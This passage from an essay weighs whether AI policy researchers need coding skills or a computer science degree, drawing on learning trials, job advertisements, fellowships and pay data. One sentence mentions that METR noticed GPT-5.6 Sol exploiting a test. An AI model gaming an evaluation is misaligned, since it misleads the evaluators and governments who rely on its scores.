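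In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that American graduates' high initial earnings return to degrees in applied subjects, such as computer science and engineering, falls by more than half in the first decade of working life. They argue that employers keep asking for new skills, so what graduates learned at university becomes less valuable.

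This is only a rough guide to policy work, because earnings measure what employers pay for, and a policy researcher needs to understand new methods more than to use them. But it suggests testing the delay model's assumption that any gain from study lasts a whole career. If the gain instead halves every ten years, three months of study has to raise productivity at first by about 7% instead of 1.3% to be worthwhile at the 5% rate, and by about 12% instead of 5.7% at the 20% rate. The increase is smaller at the 20% rate because the person expects fewer years in which to use the knowledge.

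AI safety probably changes faster than most technical fields. ARENA says leading techniques can become obsolete within months, and it has to keep revising its course. One participant in 2026 already wondered whether the course spent too much time on mechanistic interpretability. Some older knowledge stays useful, though. Confidence intervals work as they did decades ago, and a reader who has learned to look for the number of attempts in an evaluation can still do so with next year's models. Someone who studies early should probably concentrate on statistics and how to read an experiment, and learn particular tools when they need them.

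### Do people learn less when AI helps?

AI assistants can write the code for most beginner exercises and explain every line, but they may not reduce the time needed to learn the material. In several trials, people who used AI did well at their exercises but learned less from them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the engineers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding mistakes in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance.

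Shen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The company sells AI coding assistants, and a result that goes against its commercial interest is a little more believable. But the trial was small, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. A policy researcher who has never programmed might learn even less from code that an AI wrote, or might give up without its help.

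How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Seven of Shen and Tamkin's participants asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as people without AI, and took 22 minutes. Four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

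Randomised trials in other subjects give better evidence that the way people use AI matters. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. On an unassisted test, students who had used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only the lecture slides, while students who had used AI without that structure scored only 0.09 higher. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial with 54 people in which learners who ran and corrected code in a structured AI environment also gained more than those who used an ordinary chatbot, but the researchers were testing their own system.

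Without such guidance, learners who do well on exercises can overestimate their progress. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial with about 1,000 high school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised maths practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of 29 students who had used AI could not recall any line of the program they had submitted, compared with 1 of 26 who had worked without it. This result matters less than results from a quiz on concepts would, because students can understand code without remembering it.

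All of these were short studies of particular tasks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that the existing evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer assistants can complete far longer tasks while the user does nothing, so they probably save more time and make it easier to avoid learning anything.

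### Is it still worth learning to code?

AI has made coding a less valuable skill for policy researchers. In the earlier example of a model that solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, someone without hands-on skill could now ask an AI assistant to write a program that gives the model ten attempts at each exercise. Leonie's month of programming would be harder to justify today if her only goal were to run small experiments.

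A researcher still needs to be able to read the code to check it. Suppose the assistant's program counts an exercise as solved whenever the model stops without an error. This error might raise the model's score from 30% to 60%, and a researcher who couldn't read the program might report that the model had passed the developer's 40% threshold. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study was worst at finding this kind of mistake. An evaluator also has to notice when a model exploits the test, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

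Software engineers may be doing less of this checking themselves. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they used AI, they broke problems into smaller parts less often, used debuggers (tools for stepping through a program to find mistakes) less, and reviewed less of their colleagues' code. The paper suggests that even reading code may be becoming less relevant. These self-reports don't show whether the engineers' programs are correct. An ordinary company can often fix a bug after customers complain, but a government that relies on a faulty evaluation might approve a dangerous model.

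Policy people who want only reading fluency would probably do better to spend the time saved on programming studying statistics and reading evaluation reports. They could write down what a report measured and what it left out before asking an AI assistant what they missed. Reading the next report without help would show them whether they had learned anything.

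## What is a computer science degree worth in an AI policy career?

A computer science degree probably makes it easier to get into AI policy, but few policy employers require one, and many accept work experience instead. The main exceptions are technical government jobs, where the rules sometimes exclude self-taught candidates.

Self-study can teach much of the content of a computer science degree for less money, so the case for the degree depends largely on how other people react to it. Employers may see it as a signal of ability, and officials may take an adviser more seriously for having one.

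A computer science degree can be a useful signal to an employer even if the course taught nothing relevant. Suppose 100 people apply for a think-tank job that requires reading evaluation reports properly, and 30 of them can do it. Of those 30, 18 have a computer science degree, and so do 7 of the other 70. If the employer interviews only the 25 people with the degree, 18 of them (72%) will be able to do the job, compared with 12 of the other 75 applicants (16%). This saves 75 interviews but misses 12 capable people.

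There is hardly any direct evidence on how much authority a degree gives someone with officials. A researcher could measure this by sending officials the same briefing with randomly assigned author biographies. Authority can also come from published work. 80,000 Hours says a single widely read analysis of a technical policy issue can quickly make someone a credible voice, even without a long CV.

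### Where the claim about Washington comes from

In early 2024, 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* cited experts working in Washington who said that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning "can be highly sought after in policy roles". 80,000 Hours did not identify the experts or say how many it asked. Its 2026 career review makes a similar claim but may simply be repeating this one, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

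*Techies Wanted* also claims that technical people are in high demand in many parts of AI governance, but it too was written to recruit them.

Levin thought the scarcity of technical people in policy was generally overrated, though he said it could be important. Locke_USA expected a degree to help a career more than self-study would. Neither offered any data, and both were writing in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer policy employers were looking for people who understood AI.

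### Eight job advertisements

Eight job advertisements from 2026 give a rough check on these claims. Two are from GovAI, for a one-year *Research Scholar* post and for a longer Research Fellow post (the latter as copied by the job board Escape the City). One is from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and covers several jobs under the title *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*. Three are from Anthropic, for *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory*, for a policy post in Paris and for a policy projects post. The last two are for a *Policy Analyst* at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university centre for technology policy, and a *Public Security Policy Researcher* at CARMA, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

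| Degree the employer asked for | Number of advertisements | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical degree | 0 | None |
| Law degree | 0 | None |
| Master's in public policy, political science or a related field | 1 | CARMA |
| Bachelor's in economics, computer science, public policy or similar | 1 | Knight-Georgetown Institute |
| Bachelor's in a "related field" | 3 | Anthropic |
| No particular degree | 3 | GovAI (2), IAPS (1) |

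The eight advertisements are a convenience sample from five employers, and none is for a government post. Even if they had been chosen at random, finding no technical requirement in any of them would be compatible with nearly a third of all such posts having one. The sample also leaves out jobs building evaluations, where employers would be much more likely to want technical training.

The employers often wanted some technical ability without asking for a technical degree. Anthropic required its strategic adviser to have experience explaining technical material to non-expert decision-makers, but deep expertise in AI policy was optional. For the Paris job, Anthropic wanted someone who had worked on a complicated technical subject and its policy questions, ideally AI, though fusion power or cryptography would do. In December 2025, just too early for the sample, RAND Europe's *Senior Research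 Analyst/Research Analyst (Frontier AI policy)* asked for experience applying computational methods to policy questions. For one of the IAPS jobs, the essential skill was Mandarin.

Job advertisements list minimum requirements, which may be well below what successful applicants have. GovAI has no educational requirements for its scholars, but it says the most promising candidates typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience.

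GovAI also gives applicants an abstract reasoning assessment and a paid work test, and IAPS sets a written task. Employers who test applicants need to rely less on degrees, although applicants still have to be selected for the test. These two organizations may also be unusually open to self-taught people, because both have received money from Coefficient Giving and belong to the community in which Levin and Locke_USA were arguing. A congressional office with 300 applications and no time to set a test might rely on degrees much more.

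### Who gets the fellowships?

Fellowships are a common way into American policy work. The organisation running the fellowship usually pays the fellow, so a government office or think tank gets an adviser at little cost. Fellowships' entry rules vary widely.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has the strictest entry requirements. Its policy fellowships require a doctorate, or a master's in engineering and at least three years of professional experience. A bachelor's degree in computer science isn't enough, and neither is a master's in machine learning unless it counts as engineering.

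The Horizon Fellowship places people in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the call for 2027 puts knowledge and ability above formal credentials. Applicants can show their expertise through coursework, jobs, research, policy writing or "deep self-study". This is some evidence against Locke_USA's view that self-study adds little, but Horizon expects applicants to demonstrate what they know, so three months of reading with no work to show for it would probably not be enough.

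Horizon rewards doctorates, but at least three years of relevant experience qualifies someone for the same fellowship level. Fellows at that level earn a base salary of $130,000 and can work at think tanks, in Congress or in the executive branch. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, earn $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Since an American doctorate often takes five years or more, someone who only wanted the higher level would get there sooner by working.

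TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. According to *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, applicants need "some technical ability" and two to six years of experience, which can include a graduate technical degree. They don't need government experience. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) describes how the programme at first looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering, then broadened its idea of a technologist and has since taken journalists, economists and public health researchers.

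TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* has biographies of 16 people. Eight mention a degree, finished or in progress, in a technical subject or information technology, and four of those degrees are in computer science. Two mention a degree in political science, and six don't give a degree subject. Both political science graduates had worked in technology, and one led work on teenagers' safety at Facebook.

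The fellows' degrees don't predict their assignments very well either. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* (2026) shows the former Facebook manager working on AI governance for a senator. A fellow with a master's in data science is helping a House committee track its proceedings.

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, and their biographies suggest that a technical degree matters less later in a career.

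| Subject of study | Fellows | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Technical (including two people who combined it with politics) | 10 | 1 |
| Public policy or international relations | 3 | 1 |
| Law | 2 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 0 |
| Not clear from the biography | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 10 |

Some of the seven senior fellows in the bottom row may have technical degrees, but whoever wrote their biographies evidently thought it more important to mention that they had run a government programme or served as a diplomat.

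### When government rules require a degree

The US government sets minimum qualifications for each type of job. A federal "computer scientist" needs a degree in computer science, or another degree with at least 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing. A self-taught programmer without those hours does not qualify, however skilled they are. Many policy analyst jobs have no such rule, so that programmer could advise on AI testing but might not qualify for a job doing the testing.

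The Presidential Management Fellowship, another federal route, took people with graduate degrees until President Trump ended it in 2025, though 80,000 Hours still recommends it. Later that year his administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms without requiring a degree. Those jobs mostly involve building software for agencies, but they could give a technical person useful experience in government.

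The EU's AI Office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract staff. EU staff rules normally require at least three years of completed university study for such posts, so a good programmer who left university early would have trouble getting one of these jobs.

Britain has mainly used pay to attract technologists. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised packages of £145,000 for its most senior technical posts, and about half of that was a special allowance for technical talent. The government evidently thought ordinary civil service pay wouldn't attract these people. Levin's doubts about scarcity look weak for jobs like these, but they may be justified for general policy jobs.

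### What employers pay for

AI governance staff at ordinary companies mostly work in non-technical departments. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, based on a survey of more than 670 people in spring 2024, half of AI governance professionals were in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The two most common obstacles, each chosen by 49% of respondents, were that organisations didn't understand the technology and didn't understand their legal obligations. A computer science graduate could help an organisation understand the technology, as a lawyer could with its legal obligations.

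The pay gap between technical and legal work also seems small. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* gives median salaries in the technology sector of $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles, a difference of about 8%. Across all sectors, people who worked on both privacy and AI governance had a median salary of $169,700, 12% more than the $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance. A second area of responsibility may therefore add about as much to pay as a technical role does, although people who work in both areas are probably more senior on average.

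Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2025) compared skills with degrees more directly in *Skills or Degree?*, using about 11 million British job advertisements from 2018 to mid-2024. Advertised pay was 23% higher for jobs that asked for AI skills. That was more than the premium for a bachelor's or master's degree, but less than the 33% for a doctorate. Between 2018 and 2023, mentions of a university education in advertisements for AI jobs fell by 15%.

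The study supports learning the skills even without getting the degree, but it covers the whole British labour market, and policy jobs are a tiny share of that market. A software company can test whether an applicant can code in an afternoon, but a minister's office may find it much harder to tell whether someone understands AI, so it has more reason to rely on a degree.

### Comparing the routes

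The costs in the table assume full-time study at an expensive American university, with tuition of $60,000 a year for a master's and $80,000 for a law degree. They also include lost pay of $78,000 a year, the salary of a junior Horizon fellow. Scholarships can greatly reduce the cost, and tuition in much of Europe is far lower.

| Route | Approximate cost | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Technical master's, one year | $140,000 | Technical posts in government, evaluation work, some fellowships |
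| Policy master's, two years | $280,000 | Posts such as CARMA's; contacts with future officials |
| Law degree, three years | $470,000 | Legal practice and most jobs as government counsel |
| A year in a technical job | No tuition, and usually better pay than policy | Experience that TechCongress and Horizon count |
| A year in a policy job | No tuition, but lower pay for a technical person | Contacts and the experience that many policy employers want |

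None of these figures includes what a person loses by delaying a policy career. For a technical person, a year in a policy job is the only route without a delay.

The law degree is the hardest to replace, because most US states require one to practise law. But it is a very expensive way to learn how regulations work, and none of the eight advertisements asked for it. A policy master's is easier to replace with experience. For example, the Tony Blair Institute's *Analyst* post was open to people with a relevant master's, or with a relevant bachelor's and two to three years of work. A one-year master's would save an applicant a year or two there, but a two-year master's might save nothing.

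Someone who wants a technical credential can also get one cheaply. Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science costs less than $10,000 in total, and students can keep their jobs while they take it. The main drawback is losing their evenings and weekends for two or three years. Politics graduates would usually need some programming courses before applying.

### What technical people give up

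For people who already have a computer science degree, the main cost of entering policy is lower pay. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The TechCongress fellowship pays $6,500 a month from January to October, or $65,000 in total. A developer on median pay would earn about $111,000 in those ten months, about $46,000 more before tax.

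GovAI typically pays $100,000 to $150,000 in Washington, so the same developer could work there with little or no pay cut. IAPS pays researchers between $61,000 and $130,000, depending on seniority and location. An engineer who earns $400,000 at a leading AI company would lose at least $250,000 a year by moving to GovAI, which is more than the one-year master's in the table costs. 80,000 Hours says the gap between industry and policy pay widens with seniority.

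Policy work inside an AI company is a partial exception. Anthropic offered $265,000 to $295,000 for its strategic adviser, about twice what GovAI pays in Washington. It would consider candidates with a bachelor's degree in any relevant field or equivalent experience, so the choice of employer can affect pay far more than the choice of degree. But the adviser develops and promotes Anthropic's positions, which is different work from independent policy research.

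The pay gap could also explain why technical people are scarce in policy. If it does, persuading more students to take computer science might not help much, because industry would outbid policy organisations for most of them.

### Who has led government AI bodies?

Leaders of government AI bodies come from different fields. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, is a lawyer. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of its British counterpart, studied engineering and machine learning at Cambridge and then founded a technology company. Lucilla Sioli, the first head of the EU's AI Office, has a doctorate in economics. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, studied politics.

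80,000 Hours cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as an example of influential policy research. The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, later advised the president on technology and national security. His first degree was in art history, and his doctorate was in applied economics.

Collin Burns, the machine learning researcher who briefly ran the American centre, probably had the strongest technical record of any of them, but he still lost the job.

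These people show that a computer science degree isn't necessary for the top jobs, but they are weak evidence about anything else. Politicians choose such leaders partly for loyalty, reputation and experience running large organisations. A leader can also rely on technical staff, which somebody in their first job usually can't do.

### Did the degree cause the success?

Half of the TechCongress fellows mention a technical degree, but we can't tell whether such a degree helps people get in without knowing who applied. Suppose 200 people with technical degrees apply and 10 get in, while 50 people without them apply and 5 get in. Two thirds of the fellows would then have technical degrees, even though applicants without one were twice as likely to succeed (10% against 5%). TechCongress has not published the figures needed to compare the two groups' acceptance rates.

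Even if graduates succeeded more often, the degree might not be the reason. People who finish a computer science degree may already have been better at mathematics, attended more selective universities or had richer parents. They are also more likely to have worked at well-known technology companies, which could impress an employer more than the degree does. The study by Bone and colleagues has a similar problem, because jobs that ask for AI skills may pay more for reasons the advertisements don't mention.

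Comparing people who won a fellowship can mislead in the opposite direction. If selectors favor technical degrees, applicants without one have to be better in other ways to get in. They might then do just as well as the others later in their careers, and the degree would look worthless even if it had helped the people who had it.

An experiment with job applications could separate the signal from these other differences. Researchers would send policy employers pairs of invented CVs that were identical except for the degree, and count the invitations to interview. Economists have used this method for years to detect discrimination. The researchers could add a third CV with a politics degree and three months of machine learning self-study, to test whether employers see the self-study as an odd gap, as Locke_USA feared.
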